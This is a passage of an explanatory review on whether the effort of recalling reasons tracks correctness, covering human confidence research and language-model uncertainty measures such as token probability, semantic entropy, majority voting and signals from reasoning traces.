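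The headline study also found almost no correlation between how hard people said the task was and how credible they found the headlines. Such a correlation can appear even when changing the difficulty has no effect, as Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025) showed in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*. Their 392 participants saw unfamiliar brands next to pleasant or unpleasant words, then tried to recall either one or up to six of the words. Recalling more words felt much harder but did not change how much people liked the brands. Yet people who said recall had been easy were more influenced by the words. In the second of two experiments, much of this link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how well each person remembered the words. People with better memories could have found the task easier and been more influenced by the words, without using the feeling of ease.

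### Replies to the failed replications

Defenders of the effect argue that it appears only under certain conditions. Ingendahl and colleagues list several from earlier research. People must treat difficulty as informative about the question, have no other explanation for it, and not have too much mental capacity to spare for the judgment. The task should also be moderately difficult. This last condition could explain the result of the headline study, in which even two reasons felt hard to list. It is a weaker explanation for the 2021 assertiveness replication, which used the original task.

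Researchers often ask people to recall an occasion when they had power, which is supposed to make them more confident. Galinsky of Columbia University reports four experiments on this technique. It had less effect, or the opposite effect, when the occasion was hard to recall. Galinsky suggests that some other researchers failed to replicate the technique's effects because their participants may have found recall harder.

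Predictions about how caring about a subject changes people's reliance on ease have been less consistent. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes an experiment in which people listed three or eight things they did that raised their risk of heart disease. Those with no family history of the disease felt less vulnerable after listing eight. Those with a family history, for whom the subject mattered more, relied on the content of their lists instead and felt more vulnerable after listing eight. But other psychologists predicted that people would rely on ease more when a subject mattered to them, because they would pay more attention to their own thoughts. Weingarten and Hutchinson found that the effects of ease were slightly larger when people were more involved, and smaller when experimenters made people think more carefully. A researcher could therefore cite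 involvement to explain either finding an effect of ease or failing to find one.

A proposed condition for the effect is more convincing when researchers specify it in advance and then produce the effect under that condition. The second headline experiment tried this with time pressure and failed to produce the effect. Replication Index accepts that a few variants may be real, including one in which people rated their memory of an event such as New Year's Eve as worse after recalling many facts about it. That agrees with the childhood study, and it makes sense that difficulty in remembering would affect judgments about memory more than judgments about personality or the news. Both findings still need large preregistered replications, in which researchers commit to their analysis before collecting data.

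### When reasons do change confidence

The reasons people list can change their confidence even if the effort of listing them does not. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people two-choice general-knowledge questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. Participants first answered ten questions without listing reasons. They were right 62.9% of the time, but their average confidence was 72.0%, so they were overconfident by about nine points. For ten other questions, they wrote down every reason they could find for and against both answers before choosing. Accuracy was then 66.9% and average confidence 69.7%, a gap of less than three points. Most of the improvement came from the rise in accuracy, which could have been due to chance, but the fall in confidence was statistically significant.

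A second experiment tested which kind of reason helped. People chose an answer, wrote one reason for it, one against it, or one of each, and then rated their confidence. Writing a supporting reason barely changed overconfidence, which was 9.4 points with the reason and 9.8 without it. Koriat and colleagues had expected this because they thought people already look for support for their chosen answer. Writing an opposing reason reduced overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points. That drop was not statistically significant, but confidence matched accuracy significantly better across the range of ratings.

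People apparently found it harder to write a reason against their answer than one for it. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in the opposing-reason group because they wrote only or mostly supporting reasons. The group's average confidence went from 71.3% to 70.4%, a change too small to be reliable. It should have risen if people treated the difficulty of finding an objection as evidence for their answer. In the first experiment, confidence seemed to depend on how much evidence people wrote down for their chosen answer and how strong it was.

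Trying to explain something can also lower people's confidence that they understand it. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) had people rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how the devices worked and rated their understanding again, usually lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was much weaker for other kinds of knowledge, such as facts and film plots.

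Participants discovered gaps in their knowledge as well as finding it hard to explain, so the fall in ratings is not clear evidence of an ease-of-retrieval effect. Someone who cannot say what happens between pressing a toilet's handle and the bowl refilling should lower her rating even if she noticed that gap without effort. The ratings were also about understanding, and a person can be certain, and right, that a toilet flushes without being able to explain how.

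### Missing reasons and hard-won reasons

People who find it hard to support a claim usually end up with fewer or weaker reasons for it, which is a sensible basis for doubt. In the assertiveness experiments, however, the people who struggled more also wrote down more examples. The large replications suggest that in such cases the difficulty has little or no effect on confidence, at least for judgments of personality and eyewitness identifications. There is better evidence that people lower their confidence after finding an objection or a gap in an explanation, but that evidence does not depend on how hard the search felt.

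The evidence that ease matters is stronger for single answers. Kelley and Lindsay made people more confident in a wrong name by having them read it beforehand. The effort of recalling a fact can also indicate whether it is correct. Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2022) showed people a staged crime and interviewed them immediately afterwards and again two weeks later. Both times, the witnesses' delays and hedges helped predict which of their memories were accurate. None of the experiments covered here shows that people's difficulty in listing reasons predicts whether the answer they are defending is true.

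## Theories of when ease should track truth

Kelley and Lindsay's list of names misled people because it made some answers come easily for reasons unrelated to their truth. Ease may be a better guide in everyday life. If people quickly recall what they have met often, and have met more truths than falsehoods, trusting a quick answer is sensible. A similar argument applies to language models, because training gives common text a high probability. Both arguments fail for false claims that are common.

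### Why familiar names come to mind quickly

*Fluency Heuristic* (Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues, 2008) explains how ease can track truth when people guess about quantities, such as which of two cities is larger. Newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones, and readers recognise names faster when they have seen them more often. Someone who knows neither population can therefore guess that the city she recognised faster is larger.

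To test how accurate guesses based on recognition speed would be, Hertwig and colleagues timed 160 students in Basel as they judged whether they had heard of various American cities, German companies, musicians, athletes and billionaires. They then compared pairs of names that a student had recognised, using only pairs whose recognition times differed by at least a tenth of a second. The name recognised faster belonged to the larger city in 66% of pairs, and to the company with more revenue or the musician with more record sales in 58%. Chance would give 50%, so speed was a real but weak cue. It may be weaker on other topics, because the researchers chose these five expecting speed to be informative.

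In a second study, students could usually tell which of two names they had recognised faster. If they had chosen the name they thought they recognised faster, they would have picked the larger city 65% of the time, but the more successful musician only 52% of the time, which is hardly better than guessing.

Hertwig and colleagues warn that fluency "can be high for the wrong reasons". Newspapers may write about a small town because of a famous crime, and a reader may recognise a name quickly because she saw it yesterday.

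Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011) apply similar reasoning to the truth of statements. They argue that people treat ease as a sign of truth because they have learned that the two go together. One reason to expect this is that a question usually has one true answer and many false ones. Suppose that 40 people out of 100 know the answer and the other 60 each make a different mistake. A listener will hear the truth 40 times and each error once. If the 60 all make the same mistake, she will hear the error more often than the truth. Shared errors therefore threaten the link between ease and truth more than ignorance does.

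If people learn what ease means, they should also be able to learn the opposite meaning. Unkelbach (2006), in *The Learned Interpretation of Cognitive Fluency*, tested this with recognition memory. People tend to call an item "old", meaning that they have seen it before, if they process it easily. After training in which "old" was the correct response to items that were harder to process, participants became more likely to call hard items old than easy ones. According to Koriat (2012), in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence*, a later experiment by Unkelbach used similar training for truth judgments, and participants became more likely to judge easily processed statements false. Outside the laboratory, people seldom get such clear feedback about a popular misconception, because the people around them may share it.

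### Why a model's probabilities follow common text

A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a large body of text. For each prediction, the training program computes a penalty of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero if q is 1 and grows without limit as q approaches zero. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty.

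Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" appear 100 times in the training text, followed 70 times by "Canberra" and 30 times by "Sydney" (invented figures). If the model gives Canberra a probability of q and Sydney the rest, its average penalty L is:

L(q) = −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when q = 0.7. With natural logarithms, the average penalty is 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.93 at q = 0.95, so a model that was more confident in the true answer would do worse. The result holds for any number of continuations. If p is each continuation's share of the text, the average penalty exceeds its minimum by the sum of p log(p/q), which is zero only when every q equals its p.

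This calculation doesn't depend on which city is the capital. If 70 of the 100 passages had named Sydney, the best-trained model would have given Sydney a probability of 0.7. Such a model is calibrated as a predictor of text, because continuations it gives a 70% probability appear 70% of the time. It is calibrated about truth only if the answers that 70% of writers give are true 70% of the time. Nearly all of those answers might be true on one topic and hardly any on another.

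In real training, most long sequences of words appear only once or not at all, so a model has to estimate their probabilities from similar passages. This can help accuracy, since textbooks probably contain fewer mistakes than forum posts, and a question laid out like an exam may make the correct answer more probable than the same question in a casual chat. But it also means that the probability a model gives to a fact depends on how the question is asked.

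The best reason to expect generation difficulty to signal uncertainty comes from rare facts. If the training text contains almost nothing about a minor official's date of birth, a model can keep its training loss low only by spreading probability over many dates. Any date it produces will then have a low probability, which correctly indicates uncertainty. This reasoning does not extend to common misconceptions, because they appear often in the training text and a model can learn to give them high probability.

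### How feedback changes the probabilities

Most chat models then go through further training, in which people or programs score their answers. This training favours high-scoring answers rather than matching the frequencies in the original text. If raters score "Canberra" even slightly higher than "Sydney" on average, the model gets the highest average score by answering "Canberra" every time. The probability of "Canberra" then moves from 0.7 towards 1 and no longer shows that many writers disagreed.

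Developers usually limit the change with a penalty for moving away from the original probabilities. With the standard penalty, the best new probability of an answer is proportional to:

original probability × exp(score / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. If the preferred answer scores one point more and β is 0.5, its odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. The probability of Canberra would rise from 0.7 to 0.95 if raters preferred it, and that of Sydney from 0.3 to 0.76 if they preferred Sydney.

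If feedback raised the odds of the leading answer by the same factor on every two-answer question, the model would become overconfident, but its answers would keep the same order of confidence. Its confidence would still separate right answers from wrong ones as well as before, and rescaling could repair the calibration. Feedback that promotes an appealing falsehood is more harmful because it also changes the order. Using a program to check mathematical answers against a key avoids the raters' preferences, but a lucky guess typically gets the same score as a well-founded answer, so this feedback can also push a model towards certainty.

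Steyvers and Peters suggest that feedback may also explain why models rarely express doubt, since people prefer answers without it. But the effect of feedback depends on what is rewarded. They also describe fine-tuning that rewarded a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener, after which its stated confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Agreement among considerations

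Koriat's self-consistency model describes how people might trust popular answers without knowing that they are popular. A person choosing between two answers draws a few considerations from memory, such as facts, associations and hunches, each of which favours one answer. She chooses the answer that most of them favour, and the more they agree, the more confident she is. Koriat assumes that people with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations, which he calls "collective wisdomware" (Koriat, 2024).

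Suppose 70% of the considerations in the pool favour the popular answer and she draws seven. Koriat chose seven tentatively. People asked to write down their reasons listed about three per question, but he assumed that many other considerations are hard to put into words.

| Draws favouring the popular answer | Probability | Answer she chooses | Agreement with her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.082 | Popular | 100% |
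| 6 | 0.247 | Popular | 86% |
| 5 | 0.318 | Popular | 71% |
| 4 | 0.227 | Popular | 57% |
| 3 | 0.097 | Unpopular | 57% |
| 2 | 0.025 | Unpopular | 71% |
| 0 or 1 | 0.004 | Unpopular | 86% or 100% |

The first four rows add up to 0.87, so she chooses the popular answer about 87% of the time. On average, 74% of her considerations support her answer when it is the popular one, compared with 61% when it is the unpopular one. These figures are the same whether the popular answer is true or false. If it is true, she is usually right and is more confident when she is right, but if it is false, she is right only 13% of the time and is more confident when she is wrong. Her confidence has an AUROC (counting ties as half) of 0.79 on questions where the popular answer is true and 0.21 where it is false. On an even mixture of the two, it would be 0.5.

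Confidence follows the popularity of an answer rather than its correctness, a pattern Koriat calls the consensuality principle. He arrived at it through a puzzling result from 1975, when he asked people to match pairs of opposites in unfamiliar languages, such as Yoruba, with their English translations. Although they didn't know the languages, they were right 54% of the time when they called their answer a wild guess and 66% when they thought it reasonably likely to be right. Koriat then included many pairs that most people would match wrongly, and on those pairs people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

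He found the same reversal when 41 people answered 105 general-knowledge questions. The gamma correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.47 on questions that most people got right and −0.24 on questions that most got wrong. *The Self-Consistency Theory of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat and Adiv, 2015) reviews similar evidence from several other kinds of judgment.

The model can also explain how quickly people answer. In one version, a person stops searching as soon as three considerations in a row agree. With the same 70% pool, the first three all favour the popular answer 34% of the time and the unpopular one 3% of the time, so 93% of the quickest answers are popular. People in the general-knowledge study did choose popular answers faster, even when those answers were wrong. But Koriat points out that speed may only accompany agreement. A researcher can use speed to estimate how far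 a person's considerations agree even if that person pays no attention to it.

Koriat also argues that people base their confidence on the effort and conflict they experienced while answering, and mostly ignore the content of the reasons they considered. He cites an experiment in which people who listed four reasons for an answer were less confident than people who listed one. Similar effects have replicated poorly, so the experiment is weak support for his claim.

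Among the general-knowledge questions, those that produced higher confidence in the popular answer also tended to produce higher confidence in the unpopular one (r = .69). The simple model wrongly predicts that confidence in the unpopular answer should be slightly lower for these questions. Koriat attributes the correlation to accessibility, the amount of information that a question brings to mind, which seems to raise confidence in either answer.

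Steyvers and Peters compare self-consistency in people to sampling agreement in language models, but a model's samples are whole answers rather than considerations behind one answer. If a model gives the more popular of two answers a probability of 0.7, a program that draws seven samples and keeps the majority answer will return the popular one 87% of the time, as Koriat's imaginary person does. This raises accuracy only if the popular answer is true, and otherwise lowers it. Because models learn from human writing, their samples may also agree on misconceptions that people share. Benchmark studies of sampling agreement can test this.

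### Whether confidence has its own signal

In Koriat's model, the same considerations determine both the answer and the confidence. At least four of the seven considerations always support the chosen answer, so a person can never conclude that she is probably wrong. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, call a model first-order if a single internal signal drives both the answer and the confidence. In their example, someone judging whether an object is moving left or right can never be less than 50% confident, because she would have chosen the other direction if the signal had favoured it. Yet people often notice a mistake immediately after making it.

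Evidence that arrives after the answer is one possible explanation. Suppose a person's first impression favours "right" over "left" by odds of 3 to 1, and she answers "right". New evidence then favours "left" by 12 to 1. The combined odds are 4 to 1 for "left", so her confidence in her answer drops from 75% to 20%.

Fleming and Daw also propose a second-order model, in which confidence comes from a separate signal that only partly overlaps with the one that produces the answer. A person judges her own answer much as she would someone else's, by combining her evidence with what she knows about the answerer's reliability. She detects the most errors when the confidence signal is accurate and its mistakes are only weakly correlated with those of the answer signal. If the two signals are identical, the model becomes first-order and she detects no errors.

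Confidence can also draw on a separate signal with information that a person's answers did not use, so her M-ratio can exceed 1. Because an answer gives information about the signal that produced it, people should judge their accuracy better after answering than before. Fleming and Daw worked out this prediction before they learned of an anagram experiment by other researchers, in which they found the pattern. They do not claim that people always use second-order evaluation.

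*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to language models. On a first-order account, a model's stated confidence is a readout of the token probabilities that produced the answer. A misconception and a fact with the same probability should then receive the same stated confidence, and stated confidence should not improve predictions of whether an answer is correct once token probability is known. On a second-order account, the model also evaluates how well the answer fits the question. It could then state low confidence in an answer it had produced with high probability, and its stated confidence could reveal errors that token probability misses. The paper's experiments on the internals of several models favour the second-order account.

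Low stated confidence alone would not rule out a first-order readout. When a question has many possible answers, the most probable one may have a probability of only 0.3, which such a readout would correctly report as 30%. With sampling, a model that gives Canberra 0.6 and Sydney 0.35 will sometimes answer "Sydney" by chance, and a readout of the same probabilities would be enough to identify that answer as its second choice. It would be stronger evidence against a first-order readout if a model using greedy decoding gave its most probable answer and then rated a different one as more likely to be correct.

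Even a second-order evaluation could fail on popular errors, because a model learns to produce answers and to evaluate them largely from the same text. If that text often calls Sydney the capital of Australia, the model may give "Sydney" a high probability and also rate it as correct, so the evaluation would rarely catch the mistake. The evaluation is more likely to help when the model picks a name because it often appears near the words in the question, but has also learned a fact that rules it out.

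## Benchmark studies of token probability and agreement between samples

The argument from training implies that low token probability and disagreement between samples should reveal a model's errors about rare facts but not its popular errors. Researchers can test this on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. On most benchmarks, both signs separate right answers from wrong ones better than chance. But both do badly on questions that a model gets wrong in the same way every time, and such errors do not seem to become rarer as models get larger.

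### Scoring one answer

The usual score for a single answer is its length-normalised log-probability, the average of the logarithms of its N token probabilities:

score = (log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN) / N

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that the average log-probability per token helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. They used an average rather than a sum because harder programming problems tend to need longer solutions, so a sum would partly measure length. For example, if every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer and a ten-token answer both average −0.105, although the shorter one is about twice as probable as a whole.

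Averaging has little theoretical justification, however. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that it assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes true. Averaging can also hide a low probability on the word that determines whether the answer is correct. In a hypothetical example, a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", with a probability of 0.35 for "Sydney" and 0.99 for each of the other five words. The average corresponds to a probability of 0.83 per word, compared with 0.35 if the model had written only "Sydney".

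Kadavath and colleagues also provided early evidence that a model's probabilities can be calibrated. They gave Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with lettered options and recorded the probability of each letter. The largest model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct. Calibration improved with model size but worsened when the researchers replaced an option with "none of the above".

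A version of the model trained on human feedback looked badly overconfident. The researchers largely fixed its calibration on three tests by dividing its log-probabilities by 2.5 and rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to 1. With two options, this turns a probability of 0.95 into 0.76. This correction could not have worked if training on feedback had often made a wrong option more probable than the right one.

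### Several wordings of one answer

Lettered options suit this method because each answer is a single token. When a model writes its own answer, it can split the probability of one meaning among several wordings. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy of this distribution is 0.94, the same as if the second answer were "Rome". Merging the two wordings of Paris changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

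Kuhn and colleagues called entropy over meanings semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested it on more models and tasks. The method has three steps:

1. **Sample.** The researcher draws several answers to the same question, usually ten, and records their probabilities. One further answer, drawn with little randomness, serves as the answer to be judged.
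2. **Group by meaning.** A second language model puts two answers into the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
3. **Compute the entropy.** The researcher adds up the probabilities within each group, rescales the totals to sum to 1, and computes −Σ p(group) log p(group).

A simpler version of semantic entropy replaces the probabilities with the share of samples in each group, so it also works on models whose probabilities are unavailable. If six of ten sampled answers are Canberra in various wordings, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the semantic entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Farquhar and colleagues found that this version performed about as well as the full one.

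In the 2023 tests on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, ten samples contained an average of 1.9 different meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83, slightly above the 0.79 that Kuhn and colleagues got by counting the meanings. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks in the 2024 study, the average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning. Grouping therefore helped, but in about one in five pairs of right and wrong answers, semantic entropy was still higher for the right answer.

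The grouping step can go wrong. For a question about when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, the second model put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain. Programs are even harder to group, because correct solutions can look completely different. Kadavath and colleagues, who did not group answers by meaning, found that entropy became a worse predictor on programming problems as models grew, because the larger models wrote many different correct programs.

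Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one, depending only on the random draw. The researchers say the method does not help when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it consistently.

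### Errors on which every sample agrees

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested how well several methods separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from inconsistent ones. They drew 15 samples per question as well as the greedy answer, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and inconsistent if they did not. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, a set of science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones.

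Tan and colleagues had selected the self-consistent errors for perfect agreement, so a correct answer could at best tie with them on semantic entropy, and the measure could hardly have done better than chance. The results for token probability are more informative because the selection did not use it directly. Its AUROC on the same model and questions fell from 0.82 to 0.63. Across four models and two sets of questions, it ranged from 0.65 to 0.86 on inconsistent errors and from 0.46 to 0.63 on self-consistent ones. A model usually produces self-consistent errors about as readily as correct answers.

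A benchmark score therefore depends on the mix of errors. For a given set of correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the scores for the two kinds of error, each weighted by its share of the errors. With the SciQ figures, semantic entropy would score 0.80 if a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and 0.67 if half were.

The share of errors that are self-consistent may grow as models improve. Tan and colleagues compared nine models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. All nine models date from 2024, so the trend may not extend to today's strongest systems. If it does, sampling agreement will become less useful for finding the errors that remain.

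Self-consistent errors resemble the popular errors in Koriat's model of human confidence, in which people agree with one another and are confidently wrong, but many may not be shared across models. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Two models that had learned the same widespread misconceptions should share more errors than that, although the larger model may simply have answered more of the questions correctly. Tan and colleagues do not establish the cause of the low overlap, but it means that a second model can often expose an error that the first repeats every time.

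### When a majority vote makes things worse

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, keeps the most common answer among several samples. Like semantic entropy, it relies on the assumption that wrong answers will vary from sample to sample. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), Bahuguna tested two small models on the 198 graduate-level science questions in the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. Voting raised overall accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for a Qwen model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for a Llama model, but it lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

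Both results can hold because voting amplifies a model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose half of a model's samples give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one. A single sample is right 30% of the time, but a vote among many samples is almost never right. If 40% of the samples on another question give the right answer and no wrong answer gets more than 25%, a large vote is nearly always right. Voting therefore lowers accuracy by about 30 percentage points on the first question and raises it by about 60 on the second. In Bahuguna's data, the largest losses were about 47 percentage points, while a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70.

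These models scored only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so there were many questions on which voting could do harm. With a more accurate model, the right answer would more often be the most likely one before voting.

### Reasoning on and off in the same model

Writing a reasoning trace before the answer could change what agreement between samples means. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) studied this with two Qwen3 models, of 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without a trace. Each model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does, are the same in both modes. Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one could not isolate the effect of the trace, because the two usually differ in training data and size as well.

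Althoubi studied eight models, counting each mode separately: the four Qwen3 versions, two Olmo-3 models that reason and two Gemma-3 models that do not. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples. The problems came from three mathematics benchmarks with open-ended answers (MATH-500, AIME and AMC) and two multiple-choice benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro).

To measure whether errors scatter, Althoubi computed a collision index for each problem, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same:

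C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

In this formula, n is the number of wrong samples, n_a is the number that gave wrong answer a, and the sum runs over each distinct wrong answer. If four of six wrong samples give 12 and two give 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. The index ranges from 0, when all six differ, to 1, when all six agree.

Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons:

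| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

If reasoning made no difference, the probability of ten results in the same direction would be about 0.001. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, as Althoubi acknowledges, because the ten comparisons used the same problems and only two sets of model weights. Four of the ten differences were individually small enough to be due to chance.

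A more serious difficulty is that reasoning also makes the models more accurate. On MATH-500, the 8B model made at least two errors on 117 problems with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on. Those 25 are probably harder, and hard problems may tend to produce particular mistakes. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where both modes had made at least two errors. The index rose in nine of the ten comparisons, and the tenth had too few of these problems to use. The typical increase was 0.124, almost as large as the 0.133 in the full comparison.

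The other models fit the pattern on MATH-500. Althoubi had predicted in writing that every reasoning model would have an index above 0.45 on that benchmark and every non-reasoning model an index below 0.45, and all eight models matched the prediction. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, the groups overlapped somewhat.

Agreement remained the best single predictor of correctness despite this concentration of errors. On MATH-500, its AUROC for the 8B model was 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.918 with it on. On the other four benchmarks together, it was 0.869 and 0.805, and it declined similarly for the 32B model. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which the Qwen3 models got at most three of eight samples right, from an average of 36.9% to 13.6%, so concentrated errors could affect fewer problems. A user of a reasoning model is therefore less likely to get a wrong answer, but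 a given wrong answer is more likely to recur when the user asks again.

### A signal that changes direction

Token probability was less dependable than agreement. Althoubi fitted a formula that predicted correctness from six signals, including agreement, output length and the log-probability of the final answer. For the 8B model, a higher answer log-probability counted towards correctness with reasoning off (weight +0.129) but against it with reasoning on (−0.176).

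Althoubi attributes this to the trace usually settling the answer before the model writes it. If a trace ends by deriving 12, the final "12" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the derivation is sound. The answer's probability then shows how firmly the trace led to it. According to Althoubi, Bahuguna found that the answer's margin in log-probability was as large in samples outside the majority as in samples within it. The median margin was 20.52, or odds of roughly 800 million to one.

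The reversal is weaker evidence than the collision results. The weights come from a formula that also includes agreement, so the negative weight on log-probability applies to samples that are alike on the other signals. It does not imply that the weight would be negative if log-probability were the only signal. Althoubi fitted the formula once per model and reports no margin of error. The 32B model's weight was negative in both modes, −0.379 with reasoning and −0.080 without, so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the 8B model. But the weight was negative in all four reasoning models and positive in three of the four others, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

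Other measures taken at the answer were also unstable. For the larger Olmo-3 model, the entropy of the answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.389 on MATH-500 and 0.803 on AIME. Low entropy therefore tended to accompany wrong answers on MATH-500 but correct ones on AIME, although both benchmarks consist of mathematics problems. Entropy over the eight sampled answers was much steadier, with an average AUROC between 0.828 and 0.879 for all eight models.

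### Uncertainty along the reasoning trace

If a trace settles the answer before the model writes it, signs of difficulty may appear in the trace. Several studies from 2026 have looked for them there. *ERR+* (2026) compares traces from several reasoning models on mathematics problems. Average token entropy fell after an initial period of exploration and stayed low in traces that led to correct answers, but remained high in the others. *InfoDensity* (2026) describes a similar contrast on four mathematics benchmarks, but on the two harder ones, wrong traces from two Qwen-family models began with low entropy, which then stayed level or rose slightly.

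Such averages can differ clearly even when individual traces overlap too much to reliably flag wrong answers. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether an answer was right, using features of its trace such as the slope of the uncertainty. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.81 across five small models. Uncertainty fell more steeply and less evenly in correct traces. On logic puzzles, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 for one model to 0.52, almost chance, for another.

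Using only the first 300 tokens gave an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K. That could let a program abandon a bad trace early, although 300 tokens may cover most of a solution to a simple arithmetic problem. In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) found the strongest signal near the end of the trace. They trained a small network, NeuralConf, only on the sequence of confidence values, so it could not use the topic of the question or the wording of the solution.

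A researcher can also interrupt a reasoning trace after each step and sample several ways of finishing it. The spread of the resulting answers shows how far the steps so far have narrowed down the answer. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) drew five completions per step and checked whether the entropy of the answers ever rose. On the full GSM8K test, 93.2% of answers were right when it never rose and 81.7% when it did. On MATH-500, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%.

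The total fall in entropy from first step to last did not predict correctness in Zhao's initial sample of 300 problems. It was slightly larger on average for wrong answers, partly because some wrong traces converged quickly. So a model's shift from unsure to certain is not in itself a reason to trust its answer. Results from the initial sample need some caution, because overall accuracy was 63% there but about 90% on the full test. That difference is too large to be chance, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

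Zhao also reports that the calibration error of confidence computed from log-probabilities rose from 0.186 to 0.312 at later steps. This result is less convincing because the trend across the eight steps was not statistically significant, and the conversion from log-probabilities to confidence gave all 300 problems a first-step confidence between 0.802 and 0.818. Most of the calibration error therefore came from the conversion and the model's accuracy, and little came from differences between answers.

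Entropy also doesn't show which answer is most probable. If a model moves from 80% for the answer 12 and 20% for 18 to 20% for 12 and 80% for 18, its entropy stays at 0.50 even though the most probable answer has changed. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracked the whole distribution of answers in sixteen models and found that traces with similar entropy often had different shifts between answers. When a model failed, sometimes the correct answer had never been the most probable, and sometimes it had been at first but lost its lead as the reasoning continued.

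### Voting by confidence

If these signals are informative, giving more weight to confident samples should improve on majority voting. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes on eight models and five benchmarks, 280 combinations in all. None beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five reached the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

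The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. With so few differences, the tests could easily have missed a small benefit from weighting, but a small benefit would be of little use to someone deciding which answer to trust.

Liu and colleagues did improve on majority voting when they used NeuralConf's scores as weights, but their setup was more favourable than Althoubi's. They sampled 128 traces per question, compared with Althoubi's eight, and trained the network on up to 2,048 confidence values from the end of each trace. Their main model also had only 1.5 billion parameters, so it probably left more errors to correct. The two results are compatible if a trace contains extra information that simple averages discard. Althoubi's combination of six signals did no better than agreement alone on benchmarks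 it wasn't fitted to, which suggests that such information can be hard to carry over to new questions.

### Hard questions and doubtful answers

Most of these AUROC figures come from comparing answers to different questions. If a question asks about an obscure date, the obscurity alone may explain both the low probability and the wrong answer. A program given only the rarity of each topic might rank the answers nearly as well, without measuring anything about how the model produced them.

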